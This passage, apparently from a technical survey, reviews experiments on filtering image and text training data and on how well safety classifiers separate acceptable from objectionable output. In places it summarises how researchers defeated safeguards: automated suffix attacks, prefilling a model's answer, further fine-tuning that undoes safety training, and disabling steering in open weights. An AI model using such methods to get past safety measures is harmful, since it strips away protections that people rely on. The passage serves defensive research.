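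A filter that examines training items one at a time has nothing to remove when a model produces objectionable output by combining concepts from unobjectionable items. Developers could exclude one of the concepts altogether, but *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) found that this gives limited protection against harmful combinations. Excluding a concept also removes its legitimate uses. Developers can't simply train away the ability to combine concepts, because it also lets a generator draw an astronaut on a horse without ever having seen one.

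### A controlled test with image generators

To find out how much objectionable training images contribute to objectionable outputs, researchers have to vary their share and keep everything else the same. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) did this in *No Safe Dose* by training the same kind of image generation model, with 1.2 billion parameters, on seven versions of a corpus. Each model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 images, or 25.6 million image views.

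The original corpus contained 7.94 million captioned images, all made by other AI systems. LlavaGuard, a classifier that judges images against a written policy, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe. Its nine categories include hate, violence, nudity, weapons, self-harm and disasters. The team removed all the flagged images to make a corpus with 0% unsafe images, and added extra copies of the flagged images to make corpora of about eight million images with 5% and 9.6% unsafe images.

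Each finished model then generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial ones, and LlavaGuard judged the results:

| Images in corpus | Unsafe share of corpus | Unsafe images, with copies | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Unsafe outputs, safe prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
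| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

In this test, more unsafe training images led to more unsafe outputs, but the effect diminished. Raising the unsafe share of the training images from zero to 1.2% increased the share of unsafe outputs by 4 percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Filtering out unsafe images hardly changed standard measures of image quality and of how well pictures matched their prompts.

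The kind of image mattered as well as the number. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the flagged images in the original corpus but accounted for 0.8 of the 4 points, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8. Hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with the unsafe share of the corpus. A model probably needs training images of nudity to generate it convincingly, whereas it can combine ordinary elements into a hateful scene.

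With safe prompts, the unsafe rate was about 1% whatever the corpus contained. This fits the example of the religious minority, since a model has little to imitate when the corpus contains little objectionable material about the subject of the prompt. However, 1,000 safe prompts are too few to rule out a small effect. Each model produced between 5 and 15 unsafe images, so an increase of half a percentage point could easily have gone unnoticed. On a service that makes ten million images a day, that increase would add 50,000 unsafe images daily.

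### The "17-fold amplification"

Friedrich and colleagues report that a model trained on a corpus with 1.2% unsafe images produced 20.6% unsafe outputs, which they call a 17-fold amplification. But the two percentages measure different things, because the first is a share of all the training images and the second comes from a test in which nine out of ten prompts were adversarial.

The same calculation gives very different ratios in the other results. The ratio is 2.8 for the 9.6% corpus. For safe prompts and the original corpus, it is 0.75, so the model produced unsafe images slightly less often than they occurred in its training data. For the 0% corpus, it would be infinite, because 16.6% of the model's outputs were unsafe even though it was trained on no flagged images.

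With adversarial prompts, the flagged images raised the rate of unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 20.6%, so they caused an estimated fifth of the unsafe outputs. The increase would be much smaller in normal use, since most people don't write adversarial prompts. If 1% of requests were adversarial and the flagged images affected only those requests, they would add about 40 unsafe images per 100,000.

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023), an earlier study of gender bias, faced the same difficulty when comparing pictures from Stable Diffusion with the LAION images it was trained on. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% in the generated ones, an apparently strong amplification of gender bias. But captions often mention a person's gender, particularly when it is unusual for the job, and the test prompts never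 did. Among training images of engineers whose captions did not mention gender, women also made up 10%.

When Seshadri and colleagues used only captions that resembled the prompts and didn't mention gender, the apparent amplification across 62 occupations fell from 12.6 percentage points to 4.4. A similar check on the 17-fold figure would compare the outputs with training images whose captions resemble the adversarial prompts. In the example of the religious minority, the baseline would then be 40% instead of 2%.

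### Proportion or number

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that a model's rate of unsafe outputs depends on the proportion of unsafe images in its training corpus rather than the number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when the corpus held eight million images and 26.2% when it held one million. When the proportion was fixed at 1.2%, reducing the corpus from eight million images to one million made no statistically significant difference. A model trained on 100,000 images did worse at the same proportion, possibly because its corpus had too little variety.

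Either the proportion of unsafe images or the number of times they were shown in training could have caused the effect, because the training schedule made both rise together. Every model was trained on 25.6 million image views, so regardless of corpus size, a model with 1.2% unsafe images had about 310,000 views of unsafe images, and one with 9.6% had about 2.5 million.

To separate the effect of the proportion of unsafe images from that of the number of exposures, the team trained another model for twice as long on a corpus with 0.6% unsafe images. During the second half of training, its exposures to unsafe images doubled, but its unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. By the end, it had been exposed to unsafe images about as many times as the 1.2% model had after normal training, when that model's rate was 20.0% on the same prompts. This supports the conclusion about proportion, although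 it rests on a single run and 1.2 points is a small difference for a sample of 4,000 images. Wei and colleagues similarly found that, for memorised text, a larger corpus diluted the effect of a fixed number of copies.

### What remains after filtering

More surprisingly, the unsafe rate was still 16.6% when the corpus contained no flagged images. To test whether LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues ran three other safety classifiers over the corpus and kept only the images that all four accepted. This removed another 14.7% of the images but lowered the unsafe rate only to 13.6%, so missed images seem to explain about 3 of the 16.6 percentage points.

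The problem can occur without synthetic training images. The team trained a model on 1.5 million real photographs from the web, after removing everything that LlavaGuard flagged, and its unsafe rate was higher, at 23.1%. The photographs also differed from the original corpus in number and subject matter, so it is hard to say why the rate went up.

The text encoder is a third suspect. This is a separate program, trained beforehand on other data, that turns the user's prompt into numbers for the image model. Filtering the image corpus does nothing to what the encoder has already learned. The team trained models with three different encoders:

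| Text encoder | Unsafe outputs, 0% corpus | Unsafe outputs, 1.2% corpus |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (used in the main experiment) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP retrained to unlearn unsafe associations. Replacing T5-Gemma with SafeCLIP lowered the unsafe rate by 7 points, more than removing all the flagged images did. Doing both cut the rate from 20.6% to 9.6%. Removing a single numerical direction within T5-Gemma that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones did not lower the rate.

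Friedrich and colleagues think that most of what remains comes from the image model's ability to combine safe elements into unsafe pictures. This is plausible, since the adversarial prompts describe unsafe scenes and the model is built to draw what a prompt describes. But the evidence is indirect, because it comes from ruling out other explanations, and they have not fully ruled out error by the judges. A classifier may be more inclined to flag a vague or distorted picture when the prompt was about violence, and an accurate picture of a flood falls under "disasters" though most people would not object to it.

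The remaining failures also depended partly on chance. The team used the model trained on the 0% corpus to generate 16 images from each of 256 test prompts. For 57% of the prompts, none of the images was unsafe; for 40%, some were; and for only 2%, all were. A user who doesn't get an unsafe image at first can therefore often get one by running the same prompt again.

### Further training on safe images

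Developers usually train an image generator further after pretraining, often on a small set of attractive pictures. Friedrich and colleagues did this with Alchemist, a set of about 3,300 images, and the four classifiers flagged none of them. The unsafe rate still rose for every model. The rate for the model pretrained on the 0% corpus rose 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, about twice the increase that the flagged images had caused in pretraining. Models pretrained on cleaner data still did better, but the gap between the 0% and 9.6% corpora narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9.

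Training on safe pictures made the model less safe, and the researchers suggest this happened simply because the model had become better at drawing. A shape that was once too blurred for the classifier to flag may now be a recognisable knife wound. The training also went through the set about 1,600 times. In a later attempt with SafeCLIP, this schedule damaged the images so badly that the defects themselves triggered the classifier. But a schedule one-twentieth as long produced the same 8.7-point rise in the main model, so such damage is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

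Friedrich and colleagues gave their prompts to 17 downloadable image generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The rate of unsafe outputs rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Developers may have become less careful, but the models' better drawing ability may also help explain the rise, because a more capable generator follows an adversarial prompt more faithfully if nothing stops it.

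### How far the image results carry

The 4-point effect is probably real, though its size varies by chance. When the team repeated the training and image generation with different random starting values, results ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% for the 0% corpus and from 20.6% to 22.9% for the 1.2% corpus. The averages were 17.7% and 21.8%, again about 4 points apart.

The models were small and all had the same basic design. A version with three times as many parameters gave similar results, with 16.3% unsafe outputs for the 0% corpus and 19.7% for the 1.2% corpus. This gives some reassurance about model size, but the largest corpus had fewer than nine million images, while LAION-5B has billions. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about language models, for which researchers have to clean text and retrain.

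The classifiers are a larger concern. LlavaGuard labeled both the training images and the outputs as safe or unsafe, so any type of image it misjudges would be misjudged in both. Under all four classifiers, the 0% corpus led to the lowest rate of unsafe outputs, and the 5% corpus led to a higher rate than the 1.2% corpus. But the rates themselves varied by classifier, from 9.2% to 19.3% for the 0% corpus, so the order of the results is more reliable than any single percentage.

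Finally, the team varied the share of unsafe images only among synthetic images. Other AI systems, possibly with safety measures, generated these images, which may be tamer and more uniform than photographs from the web. The one model trained on real photographs had no flagged images in its corpus and no unfiltered model to compare it with, so the 4-point estimate may not hold for real photographs.

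## What training on cleaned data achieves and what it costs

Removing toxic text from a corpus generally makes the base model less toxic, but researchers disagree about whether it also makes the finished chatbot safer. Several experiments since 2025 suggest that post-training works better on a model that was trained on some of the material it should avoid producing. Other experiments from the same period found that deleting documents on a dangerous subject kept a model from learning about it, even when researchers later tried hard to train the model on that subject.

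### Filtering experiments of 2022 and 2023

In 2022 OpenAI described how it had filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. It used classifiers to detect graphic violence and sexual content, and set their thresholds low enough to catch nearly all of it, even though this produced many false alarms. OpenAI reasoned that a developer can always train a model on more data later but will struggle to remove what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of those removed did not break OpenAI's content policy.

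To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with identical settings. The copy trained on filtered images generally produced less explicit and graphic pictures when prompted for them, though OpenAI gave no figures for the improvement. For the prompt "a ceo", however, the unfiltered model produced more images of men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only images of men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

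OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. For real images, a classifier estimated the probability *p* that a picture came from the unfiltered set and not the filtered one, and the training program multiplied the picture's loss by

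weight = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

A picture with a *p* of 0.8 therefore counted four times. This reduced the changes in "man" and "woman" to about 1%, and the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had shown bias. Weighting cannot bring back a kind of picture that the filter removed completely.

OpenAI had a clearer success with memorised images. It generated pictures from 50,000 training captions and found a few hundred copies of training images that each had many near-duplicates in the dataset. Removing near-duplicates shrank the dataset by almost a quarter, but the retrained model produced no copies in the same test, and human judges slightly preferred its pictures.

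Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran similar comparisons on text in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 language models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public corpora. For some versions, they removed every document with a Perspective API toxicity score above a cut-off, using five cut-offs between 0.95 and 0.3. The models trained on less toxic text produced less toxic text, but they did worse on most kinds of question answering. They were also worse at recognising toxic language, even after further training on that task, which makes them less useful for moderating a forum or checking their own answers.

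Quality filters had the opposite effects. They improved the models' performance on the tasks, despite leaving less text to learn from, but increased toxic output. Higher-quality text is evidently not always less toxic. Books, for example, were among the best-written sources in the study and also the most toxic. The study's quality filter favoured text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. A filter that selects for educational value may reduce toxicity instead.

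### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a developer also tries to suppress toxicity after pretraining, which Longpre and colleagues did not examine. They trained two models of one billion parameters on each of six data mixtures. Each mixture contained a fixed 20.1 billion tokens from C4, plus enough text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. Adding 4chan text therefore increased the total amount of training data without displacing any C4 text. The 0% models were probably trained on some toxic text too, since Mendu and colleagues classed 2.1% of C4 pages as toxic.

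As expected, the base models grew more toxic as 4chan's share of the training data rose from 0% to 20%. The team then applied steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it generates text. A program finds the direction in that activity that best separates toxic from non-toxic text, then pushes the activity toward the non-toxic side at every token. The table compares the clean models with those trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the model predicts ordinary web text less well.

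| Steering | 4chan share | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

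At every strength of steering, the models trained with 4chan data were less toxic than the clean models. But medium and strong steering also damaged the 4chan models' ordinary writing more than the clean models', so it is fairer to compare models with a similar loss. With medium steering, the 4chan models had about the same loss as the clean models with strong steering. They were much less toxic on ToxiGen, whose prompts concern demographic groups (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The evidence for including 4chan data is stronger with weak steering, which gave the 4chan models a lower loss than medium steering gave the clean models, with much lower toxicity on ToxiGen and about the same on RealToxicityPrompts.

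### Why a familiar concept may be easier to suppress

Li and colleagues explain the result geometrically. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and many concepts correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. The team measures how much a concept *i* overlaps with others by its entanglement:

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| among all other concepts *j*

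Each *v* is a direction of length one, so the product is 0 for two directions at right angles and 1 for two that point the same way. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for anatomy. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.8 units away from anatomy, and its medical writing gets worse. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect would be a quarter as large, so the developer could suppress toxicity more strongly before doing the same damage.

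The team's hypothesis is that a model gives rare concepts poorly separated directions. They tested this on a toy model that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, where the largest overlap cannot be less than

√((12 − 4) ÷ (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

Features that were rare in the training data started out more entangled than the rest. As the team added more examples, their entanglement fell sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

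The evidence from the billion-parameter models is less direct, because the team measured how much toxicity overlaps with other concepts only in the toy model. In the larger models, it trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activity of each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan, and more of its heads yielded highly accurate classifiers, which matters because steering adjusts only the 30 best heads. More accurate detection doesn't prove that toxicity overlaps less with other concepts. The rise in loss under strong steering also fits the theory poorly, since suppressing a better separated concept should raise loss less. Perhaps the same nominal strength pushes a model further when it represents toxicity more strongly.

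### Where the benefit ends

With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan and rose again at higher shares, though it stayed below that of the clean model. The best share was similar for two common kinds of post-training, but the size of the benefit differed. When the team trained the models on example answers, the ToxiGen score fell only from 39.3 with no 4chan to 37.5 with 15%. When they used preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, it fell from 38.9 to 26.9. With both methods, the score rose again at 20%.

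Li and colleagues also attacked the models with software that searches for a string of characters to make a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on about 80% of 200 requests whether or not the model was trained on 4chan. Strong steering reduced this to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the model whose training data was 10% 4chan. The difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

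They did not test whether the benefit survives further training, which often weakens what a model learned in post-training. Anyone who downloads an open model can also switch off the steering, which leaves a more toxic model than one trained on clean text. Keeping toxic data therefore makes more sense for a company that runs its own model than for one that publishes the weights.

### Rewriting harmful text

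A developer can also keep the subject of a harmful page but change how the page treats it. *Safety Pretraining* tested this with models of 1.7 billion parameters, using classifiers that scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote the mildly harmful documents. For example, it turned a web page displaying a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The worst documents became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then short texts on the ethics involved.

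All the models received the same post-training, and afterwards almost none complied with harmful requests. Differences appeared only when the team trained them a little further on school mathematics problems. These are the shares of harmful requests with which they then complied:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
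| Documents scored 0, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags and tag-avoiding generation | about 8% |

The team scattered the tags through harmful passages. When the finished model wrote an answer, the software kept several possible continuations and repeatedly dropped the half most likely to lead to a tag. Introducing the tags only in post-training left the rate at about 30%. The cleaning barely affected the models' general ability, with average scores on nine standard tests between 42.7% and 43.5%, compared with 42.8% for the unfiltered model.

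Deletion alone made the model slightly worse. The team attributes this to the model never having seen unsafe patterns, which left it without a learned way to respond to them. This result is weaker evidence than the rest of the table because it is a single five-point difference at one model size. The improvement from 43.8% to 20.0% is much larger and came from adding explanations and refusals, not from restoring the original harmful text.

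*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, compared models trained on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining, with the rewritten texts and refusals added for the remainder. With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe before post-training, and those that got the additions after 20% or 60% were the safest. The safe-only model also answered just 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, against 12.7% for the model that had the additions throughout. People sometimes cite the study as further evidence against filtering, but none of the four models was trained on the plain unfiltered corpus. The results therefore support adding explanations to safe text, but do not show whether unfiltered text would have been better still.

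*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the rewriting of hate speech. One model paraphrased each statement while a small model trained on hate speech indicated which words to avoid. A program then chose the version that best combined low toxicity with the original meaning. After further training on the rewritten text, the chance that GPT-2 XL would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 42% to 18%. The team did not pretrain a model from scratch. The same classifier, Detoxify, helped choose the rewritten texts and judged the final outputs, so it may have missed the same kinds of abuse both times.

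### Removing specialised knowledge

Filtering has worked best against knowledge of a particular subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models of 6.9 billion parameters from learning biology relevant to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two blocklisted terms, which eliminated 8.4% of documents from the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. A less strict version sent such documents from the final phase to a classifier, which kept about half of them. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so those given filtered data repeated a little text to replace what was removed.

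The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when they could not compare the possible answers. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The team then tried to teach the models the removed subject by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with only post-training defences, which usually failed within a few hundred steps in earlier studies. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the best of those defences, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they had never had.

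This protection has limits. A filtered model could still answer a question when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so retrieval can supply information missing from the training data. The team concedes that 10,000 training steps is not much for a determined attacker, although collecting suitable text may be expensive. They also tried training on deliberately false biology, but this brought no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the questions they were supposed to fail.

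In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document, and the training program either ignored them when computing the loss or replaced them with a placeholder.

The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with placeholders in place of the removed text predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting computing power to about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their results in other sciences hardly changed, apart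 from a slight drop in biology.

This kind of filter could hide the slur in the radiator thread and keep the advice. It would have more trouble with a forum post that insinuates, without using any offensive words, that a minority poisons wells.

### Why offensiveness is harder to remove

Filtering can leave a model deeply ignorant of virology because only a small part of the web teaches it. Offensiveness is spread through ordinary language, and a model needs no special facts to insult somebody. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this difference explains the conflicting results. They suspect that removing data works for keeping a model from learning precise knowledge, while keeping some harmful data may help curb what they call propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to assist with harmful requests. They also tried to corrupt the published models from *Safety Pretraining* with further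 training, and found that the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant than the unfiltered one.

A refusal experiment by Rathi and Radford fits this explanation. They taught their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and hardly ever refused the ordinary ones. So ignorance of medicine did not stop it from learning to refuse medical questions.

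Their explanation is that the model only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. It could separate medicine from everything else but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, because both were unfamiliar. This shortcut doesn't work for toxicity, because polite training text still contains nearly every word of a hateful sentence in some harmless setting. To recognise the sentence as hateful, a model must have learned how people combine those words.

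The model trained with whole documents removed did badly in the same test, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The method of filtering can therefore matter as much as the content it targets.

Many objectionable outputs combine information with a particular tone. A post urging readers to starve themselves, for example, may give specific advice on hiding weight loss and also express admiration for thinness. A filter could remove the advice from the training data, but the admiring tone is also common in fashion writing.

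### Harm learned from harmless text

Models can also work out harmful answers from acceptable text. Friedrich and colleagues found that even image models trained on no flagged pictures produced some unsafe ones. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models work out harmful answers, using an invented world of drugs and their effects. Its rules permit the statement that drug B leads to heart failure, because a patient may need to know, but forbid naming drug B to someone who wants to cause heart failure.

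The researchers removed every forbidden statement from the corpus and trained a 135-million-parameter model on the rest. After post-training, the model refused direct requests. But when the researchers supplied the first word of its answer, it gave forbidden answers 31% of the time, rising to 43% after further training on harmless data. It had evidently learned to reverse the permitted statements. Removing every mention of dangerous effects brought both rates close to zero but reduced accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

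Rewriting did worse than deletion here, with rates of 43% and 62%, although it had done better in *Safety Pretraining*. The two findings are compatible because rewriting keeps information, which helps when the aim is to teach a model how to discuss a lynching but is a drawback when the information itself is dangerous. The rewritten texts here called the effect dangerous but presumably still linked it to the drug.

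Li, Tang and colleagues prefer to keep the text and add safety labels to it. A small classifier inserts "Safe" or "Unsafe" after every hundred words or so. The model learns to write these labels as it generates text, and to stop after an "Unsafe" one. In the invented world, this reduced the two rates to 8% and 2%, with 75% accuracy on legitimate questions.

They then trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The model that learned the verdicts in both pretraining and post-training detected 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for one that learned them only in post-training. It also raised more false alarms, with 95% of its "Unsafe" verdicts correct, compared with 98% for the other model. After further training on harmful answers, it complied with 7% of harmful requests, compared with more than 75% for an ordinary model. The 7% rate depended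 on the developer controlling the process, including mixing a few safety examples into the new training data and prompting the model for a verdict. Without those measures, the rate was 79.5%, so this method would not protect a model whose weights are public either.

### What could explain the disagreement

Differences in what the filters targeted probably explain most of the disagreement. *Deep Ignorance* and the token-level experiments filtered out a subject, while Longpre and colleagues, Li and colleagues and *Safety Pretraining* dealt mainly with toxicity or compliance with harmful requests.

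The results also depend on when researchers test the model, so a test at only one stage could support the case for or against filtering. Filtering toxic text looks more effective in a base model than after steering or preference training. *Safety Pretraining* found almost no difference between models trained on cleaned and uncleaned data immediately after post-training, but a large one after a little further training on mathematics.

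The effects of model size and the amount of text are harder to judge. Ten per cent of the mixture used by Li and colleagues was roughly two billion tokens of 4chan. If 2% of a ten-trillion-token corpus were toxic, roughly as in C4, a model would be trained on some 200 billion toxic tokens. If a model's grasp of toxicity depends on the number of toxic examples, the leading developers' imperfect filters already leave far more than enough. If it depends on the proportion, as it seemed to for unsafe images, 2% may be too little. The 4chan experiment doesn't show which matters, because the number and the proportion rose together.

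Larger models may also need less training on toxic text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, the models trained to give verdicts only in post-training improved rapidly as model size increased from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but they remained slightly worse than those also trained to do so in pretraining. The benefit of adding 4chan data might likewise shrink as models grow, but nobody has yet published a test of this on a model near the size of the leading ones.

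### An experiment that would decide it

To settle the dispute, researchers could build several corpora of equal length from the same web crawl. One would keep its toxic text, and the others would replace it with neutral text, rewritten versions, labelled toxic text, or rude but harmless forum posts. The forum posts would test whether 4chan helped only by adding slang and variety. A parallel set would do the same for a specialised subject such as virology. Researchers would train models of several sizes on each corpus, repeat the runs with different random starting values, and give every model identical post-training.

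They would then measure toxicity, recognition of toxicity and refusals of harmless requests at three points: before post-training, after it, and after further training on something innocuous. Given the steering results, they would have to compare models at equal fluency. If Li and colleagues are right, the models trained on toxic text should be the least toxic after post-training, and training on the rude forum posts should be less effective. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the virology models should show the reverse, and deleting the virology text from the training data should give the most lasting protection.

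Training the small models would take fairly little compute, since each of those trained with added 4chan data took less than 12 hours on 16 graphics processors. The large models would take far more, but they are needed to find out whether any advantage of training on toxic text persists at the scale of commercial chatbots.

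## How well automatic filters tell acceptable from objectionable material

Suppose a chatbot writes a million answers, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are objectionable, and its output filter blocks 95% of the objectionable answers and 1% of the acceptable ones. The filter blocks 950 objectionable answers and misses 50. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable answers. So only about 9% of the 10,940 answers it blocks are objectionable.

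As in the audits of web pages, false alarms outnumber correct blocks because so few items are objectionable. If one answer in ten were objectionable, the same filter would be right in 91% of its blocks. When only 0.1% of answers are objectionable, a filter would have to block fewer than 0.1% of acceptable answers for even half of its blocks to be right.

In tests of filters, often about half of all items are objectionable. Many of these tests report an F1 score:

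F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of blocked items that are objectionable, and recall is the share of objectionable items that the filter blocks. Researchers often multiply the result by 100. The filter above would score 97 on a test set that is half objectionable, but 16 on the million answers.

### The cost of each kind of error

Whether a filter that is wrong in 91% of its blocks is worth having depends on what the errors cost. Take an answer that has a probability *p* of being objectionable. Letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_block, where C_miss is the cost of a miss and C_block the cost of a false alarm. Blocking is cheaper when

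*p* > C_block ÷ (C_block + C_miss)

If letting objectionable material through is four times as bad as blocking acceptable material, the developer should block any output with a probability above 0.2 of being objectionable. If it is nineteen times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.05. A writing tool for adult novelists might use a threshold of 0.2, and an app for ten-year-olds might use 0.05.

About 9% of the example filter's blocks are correct, which lies between these thresholds. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, errors across the million answers would do 19,000 units of harm in the children's app without the filter and 10,940 with it. In the novelists' tool, the filter would raise the harm from 4,000 units to 10,190, so the developer would do better to switch it off or make it block less.

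### Misses and false alarms on the same items

Published tests are hard to compare because each uses its own items and rules. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, put seven existing test sets into one format, with about 200 English items from each, half of them harmful. Six general-purpose language models then had to decide whether to flag each item. Four dedicated filters, which their developers had trained for this job, judged the same items except for one set about everyday morality, which falls outside their purpose. These are the averages on the six sets that all the systems judged:

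| System | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average of six) | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% |

WildGuard looks best, but it and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the test sets of the same names. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so many of its misses are items that Google never meant it to catch, though they still matter to anyone who uses it as a general filter.

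The average for general-purpose models hides opposite errors. Across all seven sets, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, including someone's description of how freeing it was to come out to their parents. OLMo 2 7B flagged few harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones, including a statement without slurs that public schools should exclude disabled children.

Some of these results depended on trivial details of the question. The models answered (A) to flag an item and (B) to leave it. When Hu swapped the letters, the share of immoral acts in the morality set that OLMo 2 missed fell from 80% to 2%, but its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%.

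Most of the models were small and dated from 2024. OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.4 mini did better, with 9.7% false alarms, but it still missed 19.4% of the harmful items.

The false-alarm rates would be lower in ordinary use, because the test sets include many harmless items that look dangerous. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 0.07% of answers on average across school mathematics, programming tasks, science questions and general instructions. That is about a seventieth of its rate in Hu's test.

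Whether the filter is worth running can depend on that difference. Suppose Llama Guard 3 checks the million answers for the children's app and misses 34.5% of the objectionable ones. With Hu's false-alarm rate, the errors would total about 54,500 units, nearly three times the total with no filter. With the rate for ordinary tasks, they would total about 7,300. Real conversations probably trigger false alarms more often than mathematics exercises but less often than trick questions.

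### What a filter's score means

The threshold rule works only if the filter's scores are real probabilities. Hu found that all six general-purpose models were wrong far more often than their scores implied. A simple correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant chosen using items with known labels. For Llama 3.1 8B the constant was 9, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62 and 0.01 into 0.38.

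Every score stays on the same side of 0.5, so a filter with that cut-off makes the same decisions as before. But a filter with a cut-off of 0.2 would now block the item that first scored 0.01.

The correction also works only if objectionable material is as common as it was among the items used to make the correction. On a test set that is half objectionable, an accurate score of 0.9 means a 90% probability that an item is objectionable. If only one answer in a thousand is objectionable, and the answers of each kind resemble those in the test set, the same score means a probability of about 0.9%, which is too low to justify blocking even in the children's app.

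Developers often leave the cut-off at 0.5. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tried other values in *SEA-SafeguardBench* and found that Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma had their best F1 scores at around 0.1.

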